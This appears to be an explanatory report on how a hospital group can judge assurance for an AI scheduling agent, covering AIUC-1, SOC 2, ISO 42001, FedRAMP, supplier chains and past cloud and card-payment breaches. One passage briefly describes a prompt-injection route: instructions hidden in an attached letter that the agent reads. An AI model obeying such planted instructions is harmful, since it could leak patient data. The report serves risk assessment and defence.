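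AIUC's two requirements on society concern help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main evidence AIUC asks for here is instead the model developer's own test results. This is reasonable, since a vendor with sixty employees should not run experiments on biological weapons, but it means that for these risks an AIUC-1 certificate is based on the developer's findings without an independent check.

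### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers, and for how long

Real certificates are narrow. KPMG's covers a single product, aIQ Capture. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product", in this case a platform that coaches salespeople and checks their work in insurance, finance and healthcare. A narrow scope is useful if it matches the product on sale, because it gives the buyer something definite to compare with the contract. An ISO 42001 certificate, by contrast, may cover a whole company and reveal little about any one product.

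The vendor still has a lot of freedom to decide what the certificate covers. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the hospital group's vendor had certified its agent when it could only read the appointment calendar, and later let it change appointments, the tests would not have checked whether it moves the wrong patient's appointment.

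Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. This is clearly right for society, because AIUC accepts documented guardrails and the developer's results, but only partly right for safety, because three safety requirements call for outside tests.

A certificate is valid for 12 months, but the vendor must keep testing at least every three months to retain it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells customer-service agents. Quarterly testing is a clear improvement on a yearly audit, though the agent could still run for almost three months on an updated model that AIUC hadn't tested. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results. The standard also changes every quarter, so two certificates issued a year apart may be based on somewhat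 different requirements.

Some vendors have all three documents. Fieldguide, for example, has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. Together these cover more than any one of them does, but a buyer would still have to check that all three cover the same product.

### The AICPA's joint certification with AIUC

The certification that the AICPA and AIUC announced in October 2026, which Bramwell reported, may make this combination common. In a notice carried by Targeted News Service, the accounting firm EisnerAmper, whose partners helped develop the certification, calls it "SOC 2 + AIUC-1" and describes it as a joint venture between the two organisations.

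The pairing makes sense in principle, because accountants have long experience of testing whether a company follows its own rules, and AIUC has a method for attacking agents. A single examination could also save the vendor time, since evidence about data access or change approval is useful for both parts. The AICPA's name will probably persuade many buyers who have never heard of AIUC.

The same name could also mislead customers into thinking that an accountant had given an opinion on the agent's behaviour. Whether one has depends on who signs each part of the combined certificate, and whether the opinion covers AIUC's test results or only the controls around them. The two parts also need the same scope. If the SOC 2 description covers the vendor's whole platform but AIUC tested only one agent in one configuration, the platform's other agents remain untested even if both results are clean.

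### From a model's results to the hospital's agent

The model inside the agent comes from a different company, which may publish safety results for the model. Some come from its own staff and some from outside evaluators, whose terms of access vary. These results are often the most detailed evidence available about behaviour, but they cover a different system from the one the hospital group would use.

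An evaluation measures how often something happens with a particular configuration (a version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its safeguards) on a particular set of inputs. If the vendor changes the configuration, or patients write differently from the testers, the rate can change. AIUC says an assessment limited to the model "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". AIUC sells assessments that go beyond the model, but simple arithmetic can show the same point.

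In this invented example, the model company reports that its model recognises 96 per cent of medically urgent messages. In the company's test, 90 per cent of the messages state the symptom plainly ("I have chest pain"), and the model recognises 99 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are vague or mention the symptom in passing, and the model recognises 70 per cent of them. The average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 70, or 96.1 per cent.

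At the hospital group, patients mostly write about appointments, and only half of the urgent messages state the symptom plainly, so the same model now recognises 84.5 per cent of the urgent messages. The vendor instructs the agent to keep to scheduling and avoid medical topics, which lowers its success on vague messages from 70 to 60 per cent. But the vendor has also added a second program that rereads each message and catches half of the urgent ones the agent missed. The agent must then use the alert tool correctly, which it does 98 per cent of the time, and a nurse must see the alert soon enough, which happens 95 per cent of the time.

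| What changes | Urgent messages still on track |
|---|---|
| The model company's published test | 96.1% |
| Data: patients describe symptoms less plainly | 84.5% |
| Prompt: the agent is told to keep to scheduling | 79.5% |
| Safeguard: a second program catches half the misses | 89.8% |
| Tool: the agent has to send the alert correctly | 88.0% |
| People: a nurse has to see it in time | 83.6% |

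With 400 urgent messages a year, the hospital group would expect about 16 failures based on the published figure but would get about 66, even though nobody lied or made a mistake in the evaluation. Not all the changes make the results worse, since the second program recovers much of what the others lose. A vendor with strong safeguards could do better than the published result, so a mediocre score for the model doesn't show that the vendor's product is mediocre too.

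The table omits the model version because its effect is the hardest to predict. An update could raise the score on vague messages to 80 per cent or lower it to 50, and the model company's average might improve even if the model gets worse at the kind of message this hospital receives. The update could also change how the model responds to the vendor's instructions, so the vendor can't assume that the later rows will stay the same.

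Giving a model tools changes the kind of harm it can cause as well as how often it causes harm. A model tested in a plain chat window can't reveal the day's appointments because it has no access to them. It could get a perfect privacy score in that test and still cause a serious leak once the vendor connects it to the calendar. Someone could also put instructions to the agent in an attached letter, which it would read while preparing a reply. Testers who sent only direct questions wouldn't have tried this.

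A model's test results probably carry over fairly well to products built on it when the risk depends mainly on what the model knows, as with help in making weapons, and less well when it depends on instructions, tools and local data. Published results are also useful for choosing between models. If one model misses far more plainly stated symptoms than another under the same conditions, the vendor should need a good reason to use the weaker one. AIUC recommends shared assurance and better disclosure from the model companies, and an assessment of each configured use by the organisation responsible for it.

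AIUC's list of changes that should lead to a new assessment follows the same logic. It includes changes to the model or its safety settings, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, human oversight and the population of users. AIUC generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests, if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. For the hospital group, opening the service to children would be such a change even if the vendor didn't touch the software. (A tight chest in a six-year-old with asthma may call for a different response from the same words in a man of sixty.)

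Finding out which step failed requires good records. AIUC advises financial institutions to rely on logs of what an agent received, which tools it used and what people approved, and to treat the model's own account of its reasoning as an unverified explanation. For example, someone can check in a log whether the agent called the alert tool, but the model's explanation that it judged the message to be routine may not describe what produced the reply. AIUC-1 requires logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs, but recording the full chain of an agent's actions is an optional control.

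### The four kinds of evidence side by side

An AIUC-1 test is closer to how the hospital group uses the system than a test of the bare model is, because it includes the vendor's prompts, tools and safeguards. It still omits the group's triage rules and nurses, unless the vendor included them in the scope.

| Evidence | Process: how the vendor runs its AI work | Security: who can get at the messages | Behaviour: what the agent does with a message |
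|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Good on the controls the vendor chose, such as approval of changes | Strong on accounts, access and infrastructure; uncertain on prompt manipulation | Very little, unless the vendor made specific promises about replies |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Its main subject: risk and impact assessment, responsibilities and reviews | Limited; covers security mainly as one of the risks to manage | Indirect; auditors check that the vendor assessed and tested the agent |
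| AIUC-1 certificate | Moderate; auditors review policies and approvals for one agent | Good on manipulation, data leaks and misuse of tools; less on the wider company | Direct for the risks in scope, with tests at least every three months |
| Published model evaluation | Almost nothing about the vendor | Only the model's own resistance to attack, if the evaluators tested it | Direct for the model as tested; uncertain for the agent built on it |

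## How assurance is passed along a chain of suppliers, and how it failed in the cloud

The hospital group's agent depends on three companies: the vendor, the model company and the cloud host. Each document in the compliance officer's folder is about only one company. Even if all three had clean SOC 2 reports, it would not follow that somebody had examined the whole route of a patient's message, because each accountant examines one company and assumes that the companies on either side of it are doing their part.

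### Leaving a supplier out or bringing it in

Accountants call a supplier a subservice organisation if the vendor needs the supplier's controls to keep its own promises to customers. For the hospital group's vendor, the cloud host certainly qualifies and the model company very probably does. The vendor's managers choose between two ways of dealing with such suppliers in a SOC 2 report (US Department of Labor, 2022).

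Under the carve-out method, the managers leave the supplier's services out of the system description, and the accountant does not examine them. The managers must still disclose what the supplier does and what types of control they expect it to have, according to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The hospital group's vendor might write that its cloud host guards the data centres and destroys old disks, but the vendor's accountant would not check whether the host does so.

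Under the inclusive method, the description covers both companies, and the accountant tests and gives an opinion on both. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* adds that the managers must make clear which controls belong to which company.

The hospital group would presumably prefer an inclusive report but will rarely get one. Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for users of compliance software, calls the method "not commonly used". Linford & Co, an audit firm, describes a financial start-up that wanted an inclusive report. Its cloud provider didn't support testing by outsiders, and the provider's own report was too general to rely on, so the start-up had to switch to a carve-out partway through and strengthen its own monitoring of the provider.

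A carve-out has a practical reason, since a cloud host can hardly let in every customer's accountant, but it leaves the report's reader with more to check. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* recommends getting a separate report on each carved-out supplier that matters and using the vendor's list of expected controls to find the relevant parts. If the supplier has no report, Deloitte advises customers to plan other checks.

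The hospital group may struggle to follow this advice, since it has no contract with the model company or the cloud host. It would probably have to ask the vendor what it found when it read their reports. (If the vendor never read them, that is worth knowing too.)

### Controls that someone else is supposed to have

Complementary controls are those that a company's managers and accountant assume somebody else has in place. Accountants call them complementary subservice organisation controls if they belong to the company's suppliers, and complementary user entity controls if they belong to its customers.

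Schneider Downs explains that a supplier's control is complementary when the vendor can't meet one of the criteria without it. For example, the hospital group's vendor has no data centre, so it depends on the cloud host to keep intruders away from the machines.

Managers have to list the customers' controls under both methods. Deloitte points out that these controls appear in the report but that the accountant doesn't test them. The vendor's accountant could hardly do so, because they have no right to enter the hospital and inspect its staff accounts. Deloitte suggests that customers list all these controls in a table, decide which ones apply to them, put those in place and test them from time to time. It also warns that a customer may need controls that aren't on the vendor's list.

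The vendor is also a customer of the model company and the cloud host. Schellman tells vendors that use a carve-out to check whether they are carrying out the controls their suppliers leave to them. Each supplier and its customer therefore have separate lists of assumptions about each other, and somebody needs to compare them.

Suppose the vendor's managers write that they expect the model company to delete patients' messages after thirty days. The model company does this only for customers who choose that setting, and its report lists choosing it as a control for customers to carry out. The vendor's engineers never chose it. Both accountants did their work properly and both opinions are clean, but the model company still has every message the patients sent.

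The table below traces some of the assumptions behind the hospital group's agent. They are invented.

| Assumption | Who makes it | Who has to make it true | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and locks protect the data centre | Vendor | Cloud host | The cloud host's accountant |
| The vendor keeps stored messages closed to the public | Cloud host | Vendor | The vendor's accountant, if the vendor listed this control |
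| The vendor keeps its password for the model secret | Model company | Vendor | The vendor's accountant, if the vendor listed this control |
| The vendor chooses the thirty-day deletion setting | Model company | Vendor | Nobody |
| The model company warns the vendor before it changes the model | Vendor | Model company | Nobody |
| The model company's own host protects its servers | Model company | A fourth company | The fourth company's accountant |
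| The hospital group closes the accounts of departing nurses | Vendor | Hospital group | Nobody |
| A nurse watches for urgent alerts at all hours | Vendor | Hospital group | Nobody |

Nobody has tested four of the eight. The hospital group is responsible for two of those four, which are probably the easiest to check, since someone in the personnel office could take an afternoon to compare a list of departed nurses with the open accounts. The vendor's engineers could check the deletion setting in a few minutes. The warning about model changes is harder, because the vendor has to get the model company to promise it first.

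The list is also incomplete. Software has parts that the managers may not think of as suppliers, such as LiteLLM, a free program that many developers use to connect to language models.

### A rough calculation for the whole chain

Suppose that each of the three reports gives a correct picture of its company with probability 0.95. There are also three sets of complementary controls: those the cloud host leaves to the vendor, those the model company leaves to the vendor, and those the vendor leaves to the hospital group. Suppose each set is fully in place with probability 0.9. If the six are independent of one another, the chance that all of them hold is

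0.95³ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.857 × 0.729 ≈ 0.63

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. The calculation is still a useful warning, because each link looks reliable on its own but the whole chain holds only 63 per cent of the time. The remaining 37 per cent is not the chance of a breach, because a company can go without a control for years before anyone exploits the gap.

The failures are probably not independent. A vendor that ignores the cloud host's list will probably ignore the model company's list too, and the vendor and the model company may rent servers from the same host, so a failure or outage there would affect both. If failures tend to occur together, the chance that everything holds is higher than 0.63, up to a maximum of 0.9. If they never occur together, it falls to 1 − (3 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.55. With these starting figures, the chance is between 0.55 and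 0.9 however the failures are connected.

Raising the reliability of all three reports to 0.99 would lift the result from 0.63 to about 0.71, while doing the same for all three sets of complementary controls would lift it to about 0.83. The second gain is larger only because the complementary controls are assumed to be less reliable. That assumption is plausible, since accountants test the controls in the reports and often nobody tests the others. A compliance officer with a spare day would probably do better to check the hospital group's own list than to reread the vendor's opinion.

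### How FedRAMP passes assurance along

The US government has a more formal system for this, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011 so that federal agencies wouldn't each have to vet the same cloud service. In the version that most existing authorisations went through, an assessor checks the service against a long list of controls, and a senior official at one agency decides whether to accept the risk. Other agencies can then read the same documents and make their own decisions.

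A service can also inherit controls from its host. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* (2025) describes software that runs on an authorised platform, which in turn runs on authorised infrastructure, each with its own authorisation letter. The software company can rely on the layers below for some controls, such as data centre guards. If its host has no authorisation, the company can inherit nothing from it, so it must include the servers in its own examination and answer for all of them.

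*ATO process*, a guide for agencies that build on the government's Cloud.gov platform, has them mark each control as inherited, shared or customer-owned. For an inherited control, they point to the platform's documents. For a shared control, they describe their own portion, and for a customer-owned control, they implement the whole control and supply the evidence. FedRAMP's template for listing controls requires assessors to confirm that a customer can inherit what the cloud company offers, and requires agencies to test the controls left to them. In principle, these requirements close the largest gap in a chain of SOC 2 reports.

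However, agencies often lack the staff to do thorough reviews, according to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. They therefore rely on the cloud companies' claims and on the assessors, whom the cloud companies choose and pay. FedRAMP limits this conflict of interest somewhat, since an assessor that has advised a company on a service can't assess that service for two years.

ProPublica's main example is GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government work. The Justice Department authorised it in early 2020, and other agencies took that as a sign it met the federal standard. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams of where it encrypted the data. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. In 2024 a new team managed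 to examine only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway that December, with a cover report on its deficiencies, largely because so many agencies already used it.

The companies dispute much of this. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. Microsoft calls the reporting flawed and says that GCC High went through an exhaustive technical review. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says that paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. But the order of events is troubling even if the product is secure. Agencies adopted GCC High partly because the Justice Department had approved it, and FedRAMP then approved it partly because agencies had adopted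 it. Wide use could therefore increase confidence in the product without anyone having learned more about its encryption.

FedRAMP changed its rules in June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that services now fall into classes A to D and that a "third-party assessment organization" is now called an "independent assessor". FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) matters more for AI products. It requires a cloud company to document each outside resource that is likely to affect federal data, including how and why it uses the resource and what it does to limit any harm. A language model inside an agent would often qualify. An agency would learn that the model is there and what the cloud company says about it, but the cloud company's description of a supplier is weaker evidence than a test of that supplier.

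The assessors' role is shrinking too. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that, under the law, FedRAMP is now expected to do the assessing itself by default, though it may use outside assessors to help. Where FedRAMP makes the decision, those assessors no longer recommend for or against certification, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. They give their findings to the cloud company, which keeps them in its own record, and FedRAMP expects the assessors to explain their concerns during its review. In *Time for a Change* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects authorisations under the older process to end by the close of 2028, so buyers would see both kinds for two years.

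### When the customer's part failed: Capital One and Snowflake

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One announced that an intruder had taken data on roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank kept the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon had SOC 2 reports and a PCI DSS certification (for the card industry's security standard) at the time, but these covered Amazon's side of the service. They did not cover the configuration of the firewall the intruder came through, which was Capital One's responsibility and which the bank had done badly. In 2020 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud.

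In 2024, a similar problem affected many customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data in the cloud. A criminal group logged in to customers' accounts with stolen usernames and passwords. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that their data might have been exposed, according to Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). Ticketmaster and the car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts confirmed that they were investigating.

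Mandiant found no evidence of a break-in at Snowflake itself. Malicious software on computers outside Snowflake had collected the passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. According to CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks*, a password was enough to get in because the affected accounts didn't have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Some of the passwords were several years old.

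A SOC 2 report on a company like Snowflake covers how the company protects its own systems, while customers are normally responsible for protecting their own passwords. An accountant could have tested every control in such a report and correctly found no exceptions, and the criminals could still have logged in with customers' passwords.

Snowflake also seems to deserve some of the blame. It could have required multifactor authentication, but it announced that it was "developing a plan to require" it only after the thefts, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. An optional protection works for customers who turn it on, but if 98 per cent of a provider's 10,000 customers do so, the other 200 are still exposed (these numbers are invented). When a vendor sends a list of controls that it leaves to customers, a deployer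 can ask why the vendor doesn't make some of them compulsory.

If the hospital group's vendor kept patients' messages in a Snowflake account, the vendor would be Snowflake's customer, and nobody at the hospital could turn on the missing protection. The compliance officer would have to look in the vendor's own SOC 2 report for a test of how the vendor's staff log in to Snowflake.

### When the provider's part failed: Microsoft Exchange Online

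Customers could do very little to prevent the 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private security experts, bluntly blames Microsoft. A hacking group linked to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

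The group had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. This let the group open essentially any Exchange Online account.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The Board found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

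ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had authorised GCC, the less expensive version of Microsoft's government cloud, before the group broke into it. The failure was partly in the standard. The Board found that the government's compliance requirements didn't consistently demand good practice in managing signing keys, so an assessor could have truthfully reported that a service met them even though it had this weakness. The key also came from Microsoft's consumer login system, which an assessor of a government product might reasonably have considered out of scope. The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older authorisations, starting with widely used or especially sensitive services, and convene experts for special reviews in high-impact situations.

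The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff first noticed something odd on 15 June 2023, and the next day a rule they had written to flag unusual mailbox access set off several alerts. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Most other victims depended on Microsoft to tell them they had been breached. The Board wanted cloud companies to provide such logs at no extra charge, and a hospital group negotiating for an AI agent could reasonably ask for the same.

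Microsoft's account of the incident was also unreliable. In September 2023 it published an explanation of how the group had probably obtained the key. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. Customers meanwhile used the explanation to judge whether the service was safe. A vendor's statement after an incident deserves about as much trust as its other self-declarations, even if the vendor is very large and holds many certificates.

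### When a connected AI agent failed: Salesloft's Drift

Drift is the closest of the four cases to the hospital group's agent. It is an AI chatbot that companies use to talk to their customers, and the software company Salesloft bought it in 2024. Drift typically connects to a company's records in Salesforce, a system for managing sales. To reach these records, it held tokens, which let one program open data in another without a password.

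In 2025 an intruder took those tokens from Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and used them to access customers' data, according to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reported Mandiant's finding that the intruder had been in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. Google's researchers said more than 700 organisations might be affected.

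The first warnings were about Salesforce. Two days later, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the product as possibly stolen, because the theft had also reached other connections, including email. CyberScoop reported that in September Salesloft still hadn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the company kept the tokens where it did.

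Certificates held by Salesforce or Amazon would have been little help to a customer here. The intruder took access tokens from a part of Amazon's cloud that Drift was responsible for, then used them on Salesforce, which was designed to accept them. The relevant examination would have been Salesloft's, and only if Salesloft had already added Drift, its newly bought product, to the system description.

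SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Salesloft kept secrets on GitHub that gave access to its Amazon environment, so anyone who got into the GitHub account could get into the Amazon environment too. A customer who read that Salesloft used both services could not have known this unless the accountant had asked where the secrets were.

The main failure was the vendor's, but customers had decided to connect Drift, which meant trusting Salesloft's cloud. SpecterOps suspects that most of them never thought of it that way, because Drift looked like just another approved app within Salesforce. Customers who had limited Drift to the records it needed would presumably have lost less.

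The hospital group's agent would need similar passes to read messages and move appointments. Before anyone signs the contract, the compliance officer can find out how many patients' records those passes would give access to, and whether someone at the hospital group knows how to cancel them outside working hours.

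## Certified companies that were breached in card payments

Much of what went wrong in the cloud breaches was in places the provider's auditor had no reason to check, such as a customer's firewall. Card payments are a fairer test of certification because assessors check companies against one standard written to protect card data. Intruders have still stolen millions of card numbers from companies that had recently passed.

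### Who binds whom, and who pays

When a patient pays the hospital group by card, the group's bank (the acquiring bank) sends the payment through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card (the issuing bank). A company called a processor often carries the messages between merchants and the networks.

Companies that handle card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements and 79 more detailed ones, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020). US federal law doesn't require compliance, so card networks impose it by contract. Visa (2009) told its banks that they and their service providers must comply. Acquiring banks demand proof of compliance from merchants that want to keep an account.

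The PCI Security Standards Council, which five card networks founded in 2006, maintains the standard and approves outside firms to check companies against it. Qualified security assessors visit a company, inspect its systems and interview its staff. Approved scanning vendors probe its website over the internet with automated tools. Broadly, only companies with more than a million card transactions a year need a visit. Smaller merchants, the great majority, need a quarterly scan and fill in a questionnaire about themselves. The most comprehensive questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them.

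A company usually chooses and pays its own assessor or scanning vendor, so strict ones risk losing customers. The scans that Rahaman and colleagues priced cost only about $240 to $3,000 a year.

Breaches cost far more, and most of the cost falls on others. Cardholders generally pay nothing for fraud on their cards. Steve Ruwe of Visa told a congressional hearing, published in the House Financial Services Committee's *Credit Card Data Processing* (2006), that the issuing banks bear most of the loss. The card networks can shift some of that loss to other companies in the payment chain. After one breach, Merrick Bank, an acquiring bank, paid about $16 million through the networks to cover issuing banks' claims, according to InfoLawGroup's *Security Assessor Sued in CardSystems Breach* (2009). After another breach, the processor Heartland agreed to pay issuers of Visa cards up to $60 million,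 according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010). The assessor has no set role in these payments, though Merrick did sue one.

### Three companies that had passed

| Company | Last passed before the breach came to light | Earliest known sign of intruders | Card numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardSystems | June 2004 | April 2004 | Up to 40 million exposed, about 263,000 confirmed stolen |
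| Heartland | April 2008 | Late 2007 | More than 130 million stolen, together with the retailer Hannaford |
| Target | September 2013 | November 2013 | About 40 million exposed |

At CardSystems and Heartland, intruders had probably got in before the company passed.

CardSystems processed card payments for more than 100,000 small and mid-size merchants. In 2003 Merrick Bank considered taking over the payments to some of those merchants, but refused until CardSystems passed Visa's security programme, a forerunner of PCI DSS. Watson (2005), in *Statement of David B. Watson*, gave Congress the bank's account as its chairman. CardSystems picked the firm Cable & Wireless from Visa's list of approved assessors and paid it. The assessor reported that CardSystems complied, Visa approved the company in June 2004, and Merrick checked the approval with Visa before going ahead. (Merrick's later lawsuit,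 as Digital Transactions described it, differs on one point: Visa rejected a first report and approved a second.)

In May 2005 CardSystems discovered that somebody had exported card data. Merrick's investigators found that the company had been keeping transaction data since 1998, against the networks' rules, and that the assessor hadn't mentioned it. Ruwe told the hearing that the gap between the assessor's report and reality was "very large", and that Visa had suspended the assessor, which was by then part of Savvis. The assessors vehemently disagreed, and told a reporter that one of the witnesses was either lying or very mistaken (Schuman, 2005, *Contradictory Charges Rattle Data-Loss Case*).

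The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that CardSystems also lacked simple, low-cost defences against SQL injection. In this attack, someone enters database commands into a web form that expects something harmless, such as a name.

Heartland, one of the largest American processors, was breached by the same kind of attack. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, reports the account that the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, gave at a workshop at the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. The weakness was in eight-year-old code for a web form. Intruders used it in late 2007 to enter the corporate network, then spent almost six months trying to reach the separate payment network, which they entered in May 2008. Assessors had passed Heartland that April, while the intruders were already in the corporate network, and several times before that with the same weakness in place. Carr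 concluded, among other things, that audits need a wide enough scope, because intruders can reach a separate payment network through a company's other systems.

Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. The figure of 130 million cards comes from a court document that combined Heartland's losses with Hannaford's, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*.

Target, the retail chain, was certified in September 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which draws on press reports and outside experts, dates the break-in to 12 November. The intruders used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing and similar tasks. Target's security software raised several alarms, but staff didn't act on them. Besides card numbers, the thieves took personal details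 of up to 70 million customers. Target had reported costs of $248 million by the time of the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon's security consultants to test its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that they found an intruder inside the network could take control of every cash register in every store. The network was probably about as open in September.

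### Visa's position on breached companies

The card networks' standard answer to cases like these is that the company was not compliant when it was breached. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, told a conference in March 2009 that "No compromised entity to date has been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach, The Green Sheet reported. Visa based this on forensic reviews of past breaches, according to a statement quoted in *Pointer* (Dissent, 2009).

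The breached companies may well have been out of compliance at the time, but that would be unsurprising, because a company has to meet every applicable requirement to comply. If each of the 79 detailed requirements had a 99 per cent chance of being in place on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of all 79 being in place would be 0.99^79, or about 45 per cent. More than half of fairly careful companies would therefore be out of compliance on any given day, whether or not they were breached. Investigators who arrive after a theft also know where to look for lapses.

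Figures on individual requirements are better evidence for the networks. Verizon's Ciske van Oosten told eWeek that only 8.4 per cent of organisations with a confirmed card breach were meeting the requirement to track and monitor access at the time. Such a low figure suggests that many of these companies had a serious gap, and that the investigators weren't just looking for technicalities.

Neither fact would have helped a customer beforehand. In December 2008, a year after intruders got into Heartland's systems, a shop choosing the company could still have found it on Visa's published list of compliant processors. Visa removed Heartland from the list only in March 2009, about two months after Heartland announced the breach. It also removed a second breached processor, according to its statement in *Visa confirms RBS WorldPay also placed on probation* (2009). Heartland kept processing Visa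 payments under special conditions while it was off the list, and was back on it on 4 May, according to *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List* (Dissent, 2009).

The trade magazine Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa might have removed the two processors to protect itself in any lawsuits. Whatever the motive, the removal changed the official record after the problem was widely known. Richey was talking about whether a company complies today, but a customer can see only whether it has passed an assessment.

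### Does compliance lapse between assessments?

The networks can reply that assessors judge a company on a particular day and that the company then falls out of compliance. Verizon, which carries out these assessments, publishes figures on the share of organisations that maintain full compliance. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* gives that share as 48.4 per cent in 2015, 55.4 per cent in 2016 and 52.5 per cent in 2017. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) reports that it had fallen to 27.9 per cent.

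Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, which has data up to 2023, examines interim assessments. These take place several months before the annual assessment, so they catch companies that meet the requirements only in time for it. Fewer than half of the organisations showed that they could sustain their security programme during the five years that version 3.2.1 of the standard was in force. The requirement they were worst at sustaining was regular security testing. The data cover only organisations that Verizon assessed, and Verizon sells help with the problem, but a company has little reason to appear less secure than it is to its own assessor.

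So compliance does often lapse, but lapses don't explain the first two cases. CardSystems had been keeping forbidden data for about six years when Visa approved it. *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) quotes a reply in which Heartland insisted that nothing significant had changed in its systems between its April assessment and the May intrusion. Heartland meant this as a defence, but if it was right, the assessors had passed a system that already had the weakness. Target's case could be a lapse, although the state of its network makes that hard to accept without evidence from September.

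More frequent checks help with lapses, but if a check can't find a flaw, doing it four times a year instead of once adds very little.

### Buying certificates for a shop full of holes

In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues tested the checks directly by building an online shop that looked like a normal business and planting 35 security flaws in it. Six concerned how the shop stored card data and passwords, which nobody can see from outside. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and under the industry's rules a merchant must fix 26 of those to pass.

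The researchers then bought scans, or used free trials, from six companies, four of them approved by the council. The other two sold card-security scans without its approval. After each first scan, the researchers fixed only what the scanner required and ordered another, until the shop passed. All six companies certified the shop with major flaws still in place.

| Scanner, by price | Approved by the council? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
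|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two companies, same technology) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Two companies used the same scanning technology, and one charged six times as much as the other. The best scanner was one of the expensive ones, but the cheapest approved scanner came second.

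Some of the flaws got through because the scanners missed them. None of the six detected that the shop sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption, and none found either of the two SQL injection flaws, the kind of weakness that had let intruders into Heartland a decade earlier. The scanners had apparently tested for such flaws, since each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The best one falsely reported SQL injection in a harmless feature for switching currencies, and the researchers had to change that feature to get their certificate, although the real flaws remained.

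The scanners detected other flaws but let them pass. All six found that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which should mean automatic failure, but only two treated it that way. In the body of the paper, the researchers count five of the six as breaking the council's scanning guidelines by passing problems they had detected (the abstract gives the number as six). Better technology wouldn't fix this, because the scanners had already found these flaws.

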